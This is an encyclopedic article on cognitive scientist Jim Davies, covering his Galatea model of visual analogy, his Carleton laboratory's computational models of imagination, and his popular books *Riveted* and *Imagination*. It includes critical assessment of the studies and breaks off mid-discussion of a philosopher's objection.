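# Jim Davies: research, books and public writing, from Georgia Tech to Carleton University

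## Education and the doctoral theory of visual analogy

Jim Davies is a cognitive scientist and full professor at Carleton University in Ottawa, where he directs the Science of Imagination Laboratory. On his homepage, *Jim Davies*, he says he studies how people generate visual scenes in their imagination. Much of that research consists of writing computer programs that imitate some part of human thinking. He has also written three popular science books and co-hosts a podcast on the brain. For his doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta, he studied the narrower question of how far the look of an old problem can help someone solve a new one.

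Davies earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy from the State University of New York at Oswego in 1993, according to ExpertFile's *Jim Davies*, and then a master's in experimental psychology at Georgia Tech. Neurotree's *Jim Davies*, an entry in a database of academic mentors and their students, dates his master's work with Dorrit Billman to 1995–1997 and his doctoral work with Ashok Goel and Nancy Nersessian to 1997–2004. Goel builds AI systems that design things and solve problems by analogy, and Nersessian studies how scientists reason, including the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. Davies's doctorate was in computer science, with a certificate in cognitive science, according to his profile in The Conversation. He then worked in bioinformatics at Queen's University in Ontario, with Janice Glasgow as his mentor, and moved to Carleton in 2006.

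### A theory that has to run

Davies's doctorate centred on a computational cognitive model, a computer program that reproduces how people perform a mental task in order to test a theory of that task. A psychological theory stated in words can leave open exactly what information the mind holds and how it processes that information, but a programmer has to specify both for the program to run. Davies, Goel and Nersessian (2009) make this point in *A Computational Model of Visual Analogies in Design* about their own program, which they say "makes specific commitments" about visual representations and the reasoning that uses them.

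If the program solves the problem, the ingredients of the theory are enough to solve it. This test is useful because a theory that sounds complete on paper may lack a step. But a program with different ingredients might solve the same problem, so only evidence about people can settle whether they think this way.

Davies chose analogy as his task. In the encyclopedia article *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines analogy as a kind of similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different sets of things, whether or not the things are alike. In problem solving, an analogy lets someone reuse the solution of a familiar problem (the source case) on a new one (the target problem). The person has to recall a suitable source case and then work out a mapping, a list of which element of the source corresponds to which element of the target. The last step is transfer, which means carrying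 over the steps of the old solution and adapting them.

### The fortress and the tumour

Davies's running example comes from a classic line of experiments. A doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour and cannot operate. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that their effects add up where they meet, at the tumour. People rarely find this solution unaided. Of the 42 participants tested by the psychologist Karl Duncker, who devised the problem, 2 found it, both after prompting.

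Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested whether a story about a different subject would help. In their story, a general wants to capture a fortress from which many roads radiate. The roads are mined so that a large force would set off the mines but small groups can pass safely. The general divides his army and sends each group down a different road so that they converge on the fortress at the same time. All ten students who read this story and were told to try using it as a hint proposed the converging rays, compared with none of the ten students who were given no story.

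Far fewer students solved the tumour problem without a hint. In a later experiment, Gick and Holyoak had students memorise three stories, with the fortress story in the middle, for what was presented as a memory test, and then try the problem. Of the 12 students told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it (92%), compared with 3 of the 15 who were not told (20%). Two of those three gave only part of the answer and said they had not considered the stories, so perhaps only one student noticed the analogy and used it. Both groups recalled the fortress story about equally well, at 32 and 34 of its 43 propositions, so most students without the hint remembered the story but did not see that it applied.

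Some evidence suggested that participants were thinking visually. Many remarked on the phrase about roads radiating "like spokes on a wheel", and all 27 students in the memory experiment recalled that detail. Gick and Holyoak suspected that the phrase called up a spatial image that fits both the military and the medical problem, and they called for more research. In reading notes written during his doctorate, Davies (2003) picked out one participant's comment on the same phrase. But when Gick and Holyoak tried a diagram in follow-up work in 1983, it did not get people to make the connection by themselves. They thought that the diagram meant nothing to people at first, or that people who also had the story took its lines for literal roads or hoses. A badly chosen diagram would fail in the same way, so the result did little to settle whether visual thinking helps.

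### Four claims about visual knowledge

Most computer models of analogy at the time described problems by their causes and functions. Davies (2004), in *Constructive Adaptive Visual Analogy*, his dissertation, proposed a theory of visual analogy, that is, of analogies that rest on shapes, sizes, positions and motions, without knowledge of causes or functions. He defended four claims:

- Visual knowledge alone is enough to transfer some problem-solving procedures.
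- Visual knowledge makes transfer easier even where non-visual knowledge might be available.
- Where the steps must come in a strict order and create new objects along the way, the reasoner has to generate the intermediate states of the problem, and to map those of the target onto those of the source.
- Visual knowledge alone is not enough to evaluate the result.

Davies supported his theory with a working program, models of some visual aspects of what experimental participants did, and a psychological experiment. Part of this support came from three years earlier, when Davies and Goel (2001) found in *Visual Analogy in Problem Solving* that their program could transfer a solution using only visual knowledge, but that judging whether the solution was appropriate required causal knowledge.

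### How Galatea transfers a solution

The program, Galatea, works on symbolic images, which describe a scene as a list of shapes with properties and relations, not as pixels. Davies and Goel (2008), in *Visuospatial Re-Representation in Analogical Reasoning*, set out the vocabulary for these lists, which they named Covlan (Cognitive Visual Language). It has ten kinds of shape, such as circle, curve, line and arrow, each with slots for properties like location, size or thickness. It also has nineteen transformations, which move, turn, resize, add or remove shapes, or split them into parts. The fortress in one scene and the tumour in the other are both curves, and the army and the ray are both very thick arrows. Neither scene's list includes what its arrow is made of, soldiers or radiation, or why a thick arrow is dangerous.

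Galatea starts with the whole solved fortress case, as a sequence of symbolic images with a transformation between each image and the next. It also has the opening image of the tumour problem, and a mapping between the two opening images that pairs the army with the ray and the roads with areas of the body. Davies and Goel divide what follows into eight steps, which come down to this loop:

1. Look up the transformation that leads from the current fortress image to the next one. At the outset this is "decompose", with the number four, and it acts on the thick arrow that stands for the army.
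2. Use the mapping to find the counterpart in the tumour image, the thick arrow that stands for the ray.
3. Apply the transformation there. This yields a new tumour image with four thin arrows.
4. Record new mappings, from the old ray to the four thin ones, and between the thin rays and the small armies in the matching fortress image.
5. Check whether the result meets the goal. If it does, stop. If not, move on to the next fortress image and repeat; if there are no more fortress images, give up.

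On the second pass the transformation is "move-to-set", which spreads the members of one set over the locations of another. In the fortress case it places the small armies on the roads. Galatea uses the mapping to replace the set of roads with the set of body areas, and places the thin rays around the body. This produces the third tumour image, which is the solution.

The procedure would fail without the new mappings in the fourth step. The thin rays do not exist in the opening image, so Galatea's initial mapping does not cover them, and the program would have nothing to attach "move-to-set" to. This is the reasoning behind Davies's claim about ordered procedures. Anyone transferring a procedure that creates new objects has to keep track of what those objects correspond to at each stage.

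Differences in number also cause trouble. An earlier version of Galatea moved each small army to its own road individually, so it worked only if there were exactly as many body areas as roads. Grouping the armies, roads, rays and body areas into sets removed that restriction. Another case is the number of pieces that "decompose" makes, which is four in the fortress example. That number carries over to the rays, which does no harm because the tumour problem does not depend on having exactly four.

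Even a correct analogy can give the wrong answer if the remembered solution is stored in the wrong form. Davies and Goel imagine someone who has to feed six people with one rectangular pizza and remembers cutting a sheet cake for four. If the remembered step is "cut into four pieces", copying it gives four slices of pizza for six people. Davies and Goel instead replace the number with a small function, so the step becomes "cut into as many pieces as there are cake eaters". During transfer, the mapping replaces the cake eaters with the pizza eaters, and the function counts them to give six slices.

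### What shapes add, and what they leave out

Davies and Goel use what they call an ontological mismatch to explain why someone would use pictures to solve a problem given in words. A mismatch occurs when two things that need to line up belong to different classes in the reasoner's knowledge. If a reasoner thinks of an army as a group of soldiers and of a ray as energy with a certain intensity, "break it up into smaller groups" makes sense for the army but not for the ray, which has no members to divide. This fits Duncker's finding that people did not readily think of rays as divisible, and that more of them found the solution when he wrote "particles" instead.

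The proposed solution is to redraw the army and the ray as shapes. Each can be a line, and any line can be split. The reasoner solves the problem with lines and then translates the result back, so splitting the line becomes spreading the ray's intensity over several weaker rays. Davies and Goel also give an everyday example. A person who knows how to load film into a camera can work out how to put batteries into a tape recorder, because both jobs involve fitting a cylinder into a box. Knowing that both machines are recording devices doesn't help here.

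Drawing is one of several ways to get around mismatches. Davies and Goel describe a system by Yarlett and Ramscar that instead uses statistics of how words occur together in text. They also grant that a careful programmer can describe the army and the ray without a mismatch, though they expect mismatches in any large store of knowledge. Galatea covers only the transfer between one set of shapes and another. In 2008, translating words into shapes and back was still only planned. The program therefore gives good support to the claim that visual knowledge can be enough, but rather less to the claim that it helps a reasoner who has other knowledge.

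Gick and Holyoak had pointed out that the analogy is flawed because the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays themselves would destroy the healthy tissue. Galatea's shapes leave out causes, which removes this flaw and makes transfer easier. But the shapes also don't show whether four weak rays add up to a lethal dose at the tumour, or whether each is weak enough to spare the healthy tissue. The goal that Galatea checks at the end of each pass is therefore in non-visual terms. Davies and Goel say that visual knowledge suffices only for some cases and that knowledge of goals, plans and causes would help.

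### How much Galatea does for itself

Galatea's most obvious limit is that it starts with the mapping already in place. Students in the hint condition had to pick the right story out of three and work out how its parts matched the problem. Students without a hint mostly failed even earlier, because they never thought of the story. Galatea begins after both steps, so it does little to explain the 20% figure, the most striking result in the experiments.

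Davies and Goel reply that transfer was the neglected part. Several programs by other researchers could already find mappings between visual scenes, two of them using the fortress and tumour example, but did not transfer a solution. Others could retrieve a similar drawing from memory. Davies and Goel therefore "confidently conjecture" that visual knowledge alone can support retrieval and mapping as well as transfer. *Proteus* partly supports this conjecture by presenting a system of the same name that addresses all the major subtasks of analogy using visuospatial knowledge. It too examines where such knowledge is insufficient and other kinds are needed.

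The descriptions are a harder problem. Galatea receives its symbolic images ready-made rather than working out what a drawing contains. Much of the insight in the tumour problem lies in seeing an army and a ray as the same sort of thing, and whoever enters both as very thick arrows has already had that insight. The choice of shape is also fairly free. Davies and Goel represent the army and the ray as arrows in the running program and as lines in their account of how words would become shapes. They justify using symbols instead of pixels by arguing that symbols are discrete and can be abstracted, ordered and combined, which problem solving requires. That is a fair reason for using symbols, but it doesn't explain how a reasoner who does not yet know the answer would find the helpful ones.

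Davies and Goel list three problems that Galatea could handle in 2008: the fortress and tumour, the cake and pizza, and a piece of Maxwell's scientific reasoning by analogy. One success would be enough to show that the method can work, but three are few for judging how widely it applies, particularly when the people who built the program also picked the problems.

### Comparing the program with people

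Davies and his supervisors, Goel and Nersessian, later used Galatea to model a human problem solver in *A Cognitive Model of Visual Analogical Problem-Solving Transfer* (2005). The participant, L14, had to solve a complex problem by analogy in a domain with both visual and non-visual knowledge. The case can show that Galatea's procedure is a workable description of someone who reasons visually, but it is not evidence that people reason visually without prompting, because the experimenters had encouraged L14 to use visual analogy.

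The 2009 paper extends the comparison to four participants working on design problems. Galatea simulates their visual input and output, and Davies, Goel and Nersessian conclude that the program shows how designers "might be" producing new designs, by transferring an old procedure bit by bit. Their caution is justified, because many different processes could produce the same output from the same input, and four participants are too few to show how common any one process is.

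*Transfer Across Episodes of Analogical Reasoning* (2025), which does not use Galatea, examines how solving one analogy affects the way people approach the next. Its three experiments provided evidence that people can carry a visuospatial schema, a rough spatial pattern, from one analogy to another, whereas the standard account is that they reuse a mapping between concepts. In two of the experiments, people rated solutions to an ambiguous puzzle about strings of letters. This task is quite different from transferring a procedure with several steps, but the results suggest that spatial patterns play a part in human analogy even when the material is not pictorial.

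## The Carleton laboratory: computer models and experiments on imagination

At Carleton, Davies turned from studying how people solve problems with pictures to studying how they come up with the pictures. He belongs to the School of Computer Science and the Department of Cognitive Science, formerly the Institute of Cognitive Science. According to Carleton, he has more than 50 peer-reviewed publications and has won awards for his teaching and research.

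In CAIAC's *Expert profile*, an entry from about 2014 in a directory of Canadian AI researchers, Davies says he wants a program that imagines scenes "the same way people do, with the same content in the same places". Given the words "small dog on a sunny street", such a program would have to set the size of the dog, the brightness of the street, what else is in view and where everything goes. Each of the laboratory's programs does only part of this.

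Visuo, which Davies built with Jonathan Gagné, takes a description in words and returns numbers for size and brightness. Davies proposes that people remember a range of sizes for each familiar thing and use those ranges to estimate the size of something new. Someone who has never seen an okapi, for instance, could start from what they know about horses. Like Galatea, Visuo uses analogy, but it transfers a quantity instead of the steps of a solution.

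### Choosing objects that belong together

Deciding what else to include in an imagined scene is difficult partly because words can have more than one meaning. A program that starts from the word "mouse" might put the animal next to a computer tower. In *Coherence in the Visual Imagination*, Vertolli, Kelly and Davies (2017) call this an incoherent visualisation and present Coherencer, a program that makes such scenes less likely.

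A program that picks objects for a scene one at a time can combine things that don't belong together. SOILIE, the laboratory's earlier model of imagination, used a "top-n" method, which takes the n things most strongly associated with the starting word but doesn't check whether they go with each other. Cheese and keyboards both go with "mouse", so both can end up in the same scene.

Coherencer evaluates the objects as a set. Vertolli's thesis, *Contextual Coherence in the Visual Imagination*, describes the method as a serial local hill search. Such a search starts with one candidate, scores it, tries small changes and keeps those that raise the score. For "mouse", it might start with cheese, a keyboard and a monitor, then replace the cheese with a desk because the cheese fits poorly with the other two. The search can get stuck on a set that no single swap would improve, even if a very different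 set would score higher. But it has to track only one scene at a time, which seems reasonable to expect of a human mind.

The main rival was a connectionist model, which worked in parallel. Each possible object is a node in a network, and nodes strengthen each other if their objects go together and weaken each other if they clash, until the network settles. The laboratory reported in a conference paper, also titled *Coherence in the Visual Imagination*, that local hill search outperformed a connectionist model by the philosopher Paul Thagard. Vertolli and colleagues found that Coherencer's scene descriptions were more coherent than those from a connectionist model and SOILIE's original method.

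That is good evidence that checking the whole set works better than picking by association, but it is weaker evidence about how people imagine scenes. If people sometimes mix up the two kinds of mouse, a program that never does would score higher on coherence but be a worse model of them. Coherence also covers only what a scene contains, and the laboratory's goal includes where things go.

### What people report imagining

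Researchers need to know what people imagine before they can judge whether a program imagines the same content. The laboratory published some basic figures on this only recently. For *A descriptive analysis of imagination content*, Abou-Alwan, Brown and colleagues (2025) had 23 undergraduates describe what they imagined in response to five prompts, such as "food court" and "office". Carleton University calls the paper the first systematic study of the contents of people's imaginations.

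Most of the imaginings resembled the real world in some ways: 96% had colour, 83% had objects relevant to the scene, 81% were clear and 64% had movement. But the students described only half as realistic. Just 35% had a first-person perspective and 30% were three-dimensional, while 10% were two-dimensional and 8% were cartoon-like.

These last figures leave about 60% of the imaginings as neither two-dimensional nor three-dimensional. Perhaps mental images often aren't definitely either one, or perhaps the students just didn't mention it. Abou-Alwan and colleagues present the percentages as initial estimates, which is all that a sample of 23 students can support, but the laboratory can still use them as targets for its programs.

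### Imagery in simulated neurons

Mental imagery is the experience of seeing something in the mind when it is not in view. Psychologists have often studied it by timing people on tasks. In map scanning, people memorise a map, picture it and move their attention from one landmark to another, taking longer the further apart the landmarks are. In mental rotation, they judge whether two drawings show the same object, taking longer the further one drawing must be turned to match the other.

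In *A spiking neural network model of spatial and visual mental imagery*, Riley and Davies (2019) built a model that performs both tasks. A spiking neural network simulates neurons that communicate by brief pulses, as brain cells do. In map scanning, the model's reaction times closely matched people's, which shows that such a network could produce this behaviour.

However, a very different model also fits human response times on the same two tasks very closely, as Peebles reports in *Modelling mental imagery in the ACT-R cognitive architecture*. ACT-R is a general theory of the mind written as a program, and its models work mainly with symbols and rules. Peebles added functions that shift, stretch and turn spatial representations. The response times aren't enough to choose between the two models, which could both be right if networks of neurons carry out something like Peebles's transformations.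 Choosing between them would take evidence on which their predictions differ, such as the kinds of errors people make or the effects of brain damage.

### What makes a mental image vivid

Reaction times also don't measure what imagery is like for the person having it. One common questionnaire has people rate their mental images on a scale from no image at all to as vivid as normal vision. In *Vividness as the Similarity Between Generated Imagery and an Internal Model* (2023), Riley and Davies argue that comparing imagery with vision is a mistake. They draw on the philosopher Amy Kind, who points out that an unclear mental image isn't blurry in the way the world is blurry without one's glasses. Vividness can't be defined as detail either, because a person can imagine a plain white wall as vividly as a checkerboard.

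They propose instead that an image is vivid to the extent that it matches an internal model of how it should look. The model comes from the person's beliefs and expectations. Someone picturing a friend expects a particular face, but generating the image is a noisy process. Features may be missing or wrong, which makes the image less vivid. The proposal also covers impossible things such as a cat with wings, because people's beliefs about cats and about wings give them expectations about the combination.

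Riley and Davies turn this idea into a calculation using what philosophers call a quality space. For colour, the space has dimensions such as hue, saturation and brightness, and each colour word covers a region of it. "Red" covers a large region, "dark red" a smaller region inside that, and "brick red" a smaller one again. The calculation for an imagined brick goes like this:

1. Compare the colour of the imagined brick with every colour region in memory. A perfect match has a similarity of 1.
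2. Take the best match and divide its similarity by the size of its region. This gives the vividness of the colour.
3. Do the same for texture and other properties, and average the results, giving more weight to the properties that matter more to the person. This gives the vividness of the brick.
4. Average over all the objects in the scene, giving more weight to the more noticeable ones.

Suppose the brick's colour has a similarity of 0.9 to the region that matches it best. If that region has a size of 3, the vividness is 0.3, and if it has a size of 9, the vividness is 0.1. A brick that is definitely brick red therefore counts as more vivid than one that is some sort of red.

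The calculation doesn't quite fit the definition, because its second step uses whichever region matches best, even if that is not the colour the person meant to imagine. A brick that should be brick red but comes out as a precise blood red would get a high score despite departing from the internal model. Riley and Davies address the blood-red brick through a separate error-correction process, which compares the label of the colour that appeared with the label of the intended one. To measure vividness as they define it, the score would have to use the similarity to the intended region.

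Riley and Davies also use error correction to explain a conflict in the brain research. Some imaging studies find activity in early visual areas, the first parts of the cortex to process what the eyes see, when people imagine things. Yet some patients with severe damage to these areas still have mental imagery. Riley and Davies suggest that the brain can make an image without the visual cortex but may use it to repair a poor one. People who assemble images well would rarely need it, while people who assemble them badly but repair them well would use it a lot, and both could have vivid imagery.

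One patient, known as SRB, fits this account well. SRB was almost completely blind because of brain damage, and struggled to imagine checkerboards but could imagine faces and houses. A checkerboard depends on the kind of fine visual feature that early visual areas would help to correct. A more recent study, described in Northwestern University's *Imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026), links imagery closely to higher-level brain systems, which interpret what we perceive. That is compatible with the theory but doesn't test its account of vividness.

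One weakness of the theory is that it fits almost any relationship between visual activity and vividness. More activity could mean good repair, and so a vivid image, or it could mean a bad image that the brain is failing to repair. This flexibility helps to explain the mixed findings but makes the theory hard to refute. Its one sharper prediction is that imagining familiar things should involve visual areas less, because they should need less repair.

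So far, Riley and Davies have tried out only the way their model stores a scene. They used images of handwritten digits, each 8 pixels by 8, and treated every pixel as an object with a position and one of three colours: black, grey or white. The program combined each position with its colour, and added all the pairs into one vector, a long list of numbers:

scene = (position 1 ⊛ object 1) + (position 2 ⊛ object 2) + …

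The symbol ⊛ stands for an operation that binds two vectors into one. Binding the scene with the inverse of a position approximately recovers whatever is at that position. The program recovered the colours well enough to closely reproduce the original digit.

Positions in this scheme can take any value, and binding a position with a small shift moves it smoothly across the scene. Galatea's symbolic images were lists of discrete shapes, so the scheme changes what Davies's symbols can represent. It also suggests a compromise in the long dispute over whether mental images are more like pictures or descriptions, because the scene is a description that preserves continuous space. The digits show that the storage works for very small images. Riley and Davies leave the vividness calculation, the error correction and a version in neurons for further research.

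### Trolley problems

In a 2024 paper, Davies and his student Timothy Gothard presented a model of moral decision-making in simulated spiking neurons, which Davies describes in his *News Archive* as the first of its kind. The model, called Myopic Emotion-Reason Dilemma Judgment, simulates the different judgements people make about trolley problems. In the standard problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it, which will kill one person instead. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path. Both actions would kill one person to save five, but people are usually more willing to pull the lever than to push the man.

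A well-known explanation, the dual-process account, is that pushing someone provokes an emotional response, which competes with reasoning about how many people will live. Psychologists disagree about this. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* argues that the account's founding brain-scan evidence is circular because it depends on the assumptions it should support. *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems* (2025) presents another model, which uses a parameter for response bias, a general leaning towards one answer, to account for how choices change between versions of the problem.

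Simulating neurons makes a model more like a brain in one respect, but it doesn't settle this disagreement. To settle it, researchers would have to manipulate people's emotions or reasoning and find the change the model predicts.

### Catching a ball from a curved tube

When a ball rolls out of a curved tube, it continues in a straight line. In earlier studies, about 36% of people, and 49% of those with no formal physics education, predicted that it would keep curving. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* (Jennings and Davies, 2017) reports one of the laboratory's experiments, which tested whether people make the same error when they try to catch the ball.

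They recruited 72 undergraduates, left out two who had misunderstood the instructions, and compared three groups:

- 24 students saw a diagram of a spiral tube and drew the path the ball would take.
- 23 sat next to a real spiral tube and chose from six paths drawn on a large sheet of paper.
- 22 tried to catch a small metal ball as it came out of the real tube.

(These groups add up to 69, one fewer than the 70 students who remained.) The catchers had to wait until the ball passed a red mark before reaching, so they had to move fast and couldn't simply follow the ball with their hand. A camera recorded each reach, which counted as correct if the knuckle of the index finger came within an inch of the ball's true path.

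The catchers were by far the most accurate, and the difference between the groups was large (χ² = 26.31, p < .001). Students who chose a path next to the real tube did worse than those who drew on paper, although Jennings and Davies had predicted that accuracy would rise from the diagram to the real tube to the catching task. The number of physics courses students had taken made no detectable difference.

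Jennings and Davies conclude that the brain uses different methods for reasoning about motion and for acting on it. This is plausible and fits earlier evidence that people catch falling objects skilfully while holding false beliefs about how they fall. Their own experiment is weaker support than it appears from the statistics, because the groups differed in more than whether they reasoned or acted. The researchers marked a drawn path wrong if it curved at all, but accepted a reach that landed within an inch. They also instructed the catchers to move their hand in a straight line away from themselves, which might have brought the hand close to the ball's path whatever the catchers expected the ball to do. The researchers also assigned students to the groups in a set order instead of at random.

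Another problem is that different people did each task. A related pendulum study, *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains*, avoids this in its first experiment, where each participant did a drawing task, a catching task and a releasing task. All three involved the path of a ball after someone cuts the pendulum's cord. Differences between the tasks therefore can't come from differences between groups of people.

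The mechanism is also unclear. Jennings and Davies discuss how baseball outfielders catch a fly ball. A player can run so that the ball appears to move in a straight line at a constant speed, without working out where it will land. This requires watching the ball continuously, however, and the late reach in the tube experiment was meant to stop people from relying on a continuous view. If the catchers did expect a straight path, they must have predicted it in some other way.

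### A church on a screen

According to Carleton University's *Studying emotional effects of real places by using virtual versions of them* (2017), Matthew Murdoch, working under Davies's supervision, found in an experiment that people get the same spiritual feelings from a virtual church on a computer screen as from the same church in real life. If so, researchers could study how places affect people without taking them there. The comparison alone can't show which features of the church matter, but researchers could test this by changing the virtual church's ceiling height or the colour of its light, which is rarely possible in a real church.

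Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, because a study can miss a small effect. A result about an empty virtual church also doesn't extend to services, which involve other people. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *What Happens When Worship Goes Virtual* describes a study of 43 Christian worshippers, who had lower heart rates at virtual services than in person and felt less transcendence, closeness to God and shared identity.

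### Image generators as models of imagination

By the time the vividness paper appeared in 2023, anyone could type a few words into an AI image generator and get a detailed picture. Davies wrote about these programs that February in "How AI Can Prompt Your Inner Artist", an article for the magazine Nautilus. He describes the article as exploring how image generators think like artists and differently from them, whether they threaten artists' careers, and whether they are a force for good.

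How image generators differ from people matters for Davies's own research, because the laboratory wants programs to imagine scenes as people do. The generators' results look far better than those of Coherencer, which only describes what is in a scene, but good pictures can be a poor match for human imagination. The students in the 2025 study described only half of their imaginings as realistic, and 30% as three-dimensional. A generator that always produced a sharp, realistic office would therefore be a poor model of how those students imagine.

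A model of human imagination should do more than match the students' percentages. For example, it should take longer to imagine larger rotations, and if the relevant part is damaged, it should lose the ability to imagine checkerboards before it loses the ability to imagine faces. None of the laboratory's own models has passed all of these tests.

In the abstract of a talk on AI methods, Davies calls quantitative comparison with human experiments the gold standard for cognitive models, but argues that accepting nothing else would hold the field back. On that view, an image generator could contribute to cognitive science without such a comparison, for instance by showing how much a system can learn about the look of a scene from pictures and captions alone.

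## Popular books, magazine articles and the podcast

Davies's popular books address questions too broad for his laboratory to test, so they rely mostly on other people's research. The first, *Riveted* (Davies, 2014), tries to explain why jokes, films, religions, conspiracy theories and the news all hold our attention. He calls this quality "compellingness" and thinks it has much the same causes wherever it appears.

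### Six sources of compellingness

*Riveted* has a chapter on each of six causes, which Davies calls foundations:

- People. Our ancestors depended on their group to survive, so we pay attention to anything about people and their conflicts, including gossip about strangers.
- Hope and fear. We attend to whatever might help or harm us and tend to ignore what would do neither.
- Patterns. A regularity lets us predict what comes next, so we enjoy finding one.
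- Incongruity. When something doesn't fit, we want to work out why.
- The body. This chapter ranges over the senses, ritual actions and bodily metaphors, such as the link between good things and "up".
- Psychological biases. One example is reading evidence in whatever way supports what we already believe.

Davies also argues that the older parts of the brain don't fully distinguish a representation from the real thing, which is why he could cry at *Finding Nemo* while knowing the fish were computer graphics.

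Religious ideas can draw on all six foundations. In *The Foundations of Compellingness*, a journal article on the same theory, Davies (2022) explains incongruity with the example of a tree that can listen to conversations. The tree is ordinary except for one human ability, and experiments have found that people remember such slightly impossible ideas better than ordinary or very strange ones.

The other foundations also apply. A tree that listens has something like a human mind, so it appeals to our interest in people. Villagers may hope it will grant a wish or fear it will punish an insult. If someone insults the tree and then falls ill, they see a pattern. They may bow to the tree or touch it, which involves the body. Bias also strengthens the belief, because they remember the insult that came before an illness and forget the many that didn't.

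A joke depends mainly on incongruity. Davies favours the theory that laughter signals to others that an apparent danger is safe, which he also calls a "benign violation". This would explain why people laugh on roller coasters, and why tickling works on vulnerable parts of the body but only when nothing is hurting them. A punchline violates an expectation or a social rule in a safe setting. Listeners who don't feel safe will find the same joke offensive.

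Davies thinks the most compelling things have both patterns and incongruity, even though the two work against each other. A white wall is all pattern and leaves nothing to learn, while static has no pattern to find. Pop songs balance the two by setting up a melody and then adding something new just as listeners have got used to it. He links patterns to a brain system for liking, because they give pleasure, and incongruity to a separate system for wanting, because it makes us want to know more. In one experiment with random polygons, people rated the complex shapes more interesting but the simple ones more enjoyable.

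### Reviews and a revised theory

In *Riveted Reviews*, Davies reprints the bad reviews of *Riveted* along with the good, because "science just doesn't work without feedback". Kirkus Reviews called the book "a fascinating analysis of what we find fascinating", and Nature ran a short, neutral notice. Publishers Weekly thought it superficial. The Guardian's reviewer enjoyed many of the ideas but found the structure muddled, with scientific consensus next to Davies's own untested hypotheses.

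In The Wall Street Journal, the science writer Matthew Hutson did not dispute most of the individual hypotheses, but he argued that six explanations don't make a unified one, particularly when two of them group loosely related topics. The body category included ghosts as well as sensory perception, and the category of psychological biases included colours and sexual attraction.

The 2022 article has four foundations, and the two that Hutson called grab-bags are gone. Some of the material on biases now appears under other headings. For instance, our readiness to believe flattering things about our own group falls under positive emotion. Hope and fear have been broadened to positive and negative emotions. Davies concedes that the theory may still look disunified and that later work might reduce the number of foundations again. According to a 2022 Carleton University news item, the article was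 the theory's first appearance in a peer-reviewed journal.

### Has anyone tested it?

No one seems to have independently tested the whole framework, but researchers have tested parts of it and found problems with the claim about people. Davies argues that conspiracy theories appeal to us because they explain events by someone's secret motives. Many people want a reason for an event as well as a cause. He retells a story from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard about a house that collapsed on its occupants because termites had weakened it. The local people knew about the termites but still asked why the house fell at that moment, on those people.

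In his article, Davies reports two results that he says don't support his hypothesis that we prefer explanations based on beliefs and desires. *What makes an explanation believable?* (Schoenherr, Thomson and Davies, 2011) found that participants were more willing to accept mechanical explanations than these. *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2021) again found that people generally judged explanations in terms of what something "believes" or "wants" to be less valid than those in terms of forces and causes.

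Davies could reply that an explanation can hold our attention without convincing us. But he defines compelling things by a loose list of features, including being easier to believe, interesting, pleasant or memorable, and does not require any particular one. This makes his theory hard to refute, because a foundation that fails on one measure might succeed on another.

The paired foundations have a similar problem. One study found that people were more likely to share negative stories, while another found that the articles that spread most widely tended to be positive. Davies takes this to mean that both extremes are compelling and the middle is not. That may be right, but testing it requires a comparison with neutral stories. A fair test of patterns and incongruity would require specifying in advance how much of each is best, then checking whether the same balance works for stories and explanations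 as well as pictures.

Davies synthesizes research from different fields, which can reveal connections that specialists miss. Researchers who study religion and researchers who study art rarely read each other's work, so noticing that both have found a preference for things that are a little strange is a real contribution. But a writer who synthesizes research chooses which studies to include, and the number of citations is little evidence of how reliable each study is. For example, Davies supports the idea that chaos encourages superstition and conspiracy theories with a 2008 experiment by Whitson and Galinsky, in which people led to feel out of control saw more patterns in random stimuli. He doesn't mention any attempt to replicate it.

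He has better support from observations that don't depend on the 2008 experiment. Trobriand fishermen had more rituals for the open ocean, where catches varied a lot, than for the lagoon. Baseball players have more for pitching and batting than for fielding, where the results are more predictable. These observations can't show that uncertainty alone causes the rituals, since the ocean is also more dangerous than the lagoon.

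### What counts as imagination

*Imagination* (2019) is closer to the laboratory's subject. The Junkyard, a blog where philosophers and scientists write about imagination, ran a week of posts on the book. In his opening post, *Book Symposium*, Davies divides imagination into a sensory kind, which is mental imagery, and a conceptual kind. He asks readers to picture a shape with 2,001 sides and then take one side away. Both shapes look like circles in the mind's eye, so they differ only in what the person believes about them. People can also imagine owning a bike or wanting peanut butter, though neither looks like anything in particular.

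In *Imagination*, Davies argues that people imagine by recombining remembered experiences, and he reviews research suggesting that a single system both reconstructs past events and constructs possible future ones. This makes imagination useful for planning, and he advises readers to imagine "what you should be doing to achieve your goals" instead of fantasising about having achieved them. He also suggests ways to avoid painful memories, be happier, diet, save money and get better at sports. The Publishers Weekly reviewer singles out the theory that nightmares let the brain practise dealing with pressure.

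Davies doesn't draw a sharp line between imagination and creativity. Someone who pictures an ordinary brown cow is using imagination without creating anything new. Creativity has more to do with the conceptual work of designing what to picture, which Davies hopes people can improve with practice.

He is much less hopeful about improving the imagery itself. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann studied American evangelical Christians who practised imagining scenes in sensory detail, and found that some eventually hallucinated religious images, as she did herself. Such reports are encouraging, but there are few good experiments. Some studies both trained and tested people on imagining arrangements of cubes, which can't show that their imagery improved in general.

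One of the more rigorous studies used binocular rivalry. When each eye sees a different colour, people often experience only one of them, and imagining a colour beforehand can affect which. The researchers had people practise imagining colours vividly, but this didn't strengthen the effect of their imagery on what they saw. Davies suggests that the training may have been too short, or that the visual areas that make imagery vivid are hard to change. He writes that visual imagination starts to decline in our twenties and that there is no evidence that any method restores it. This is unusually discouraging for a book with a self-help side, and it makes his more positive advice easier to trust.

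### Two philosophers object

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian, who studies memory, asked whether imagination can be false (Michaelian and Davies, *Book Symposium*). He distinguishes two meanings of "false". A false bottom isn't really a bottom, whereas a false alarm is a real alarm that gives the wrong information. Memories can be false in both ways. Davies's book says that people "mis-imagine" the future, which sounds like the second meaning, but Michaelian points out that a thought about tomorrow seems to be true or false only if there is already a fact about what will happen.

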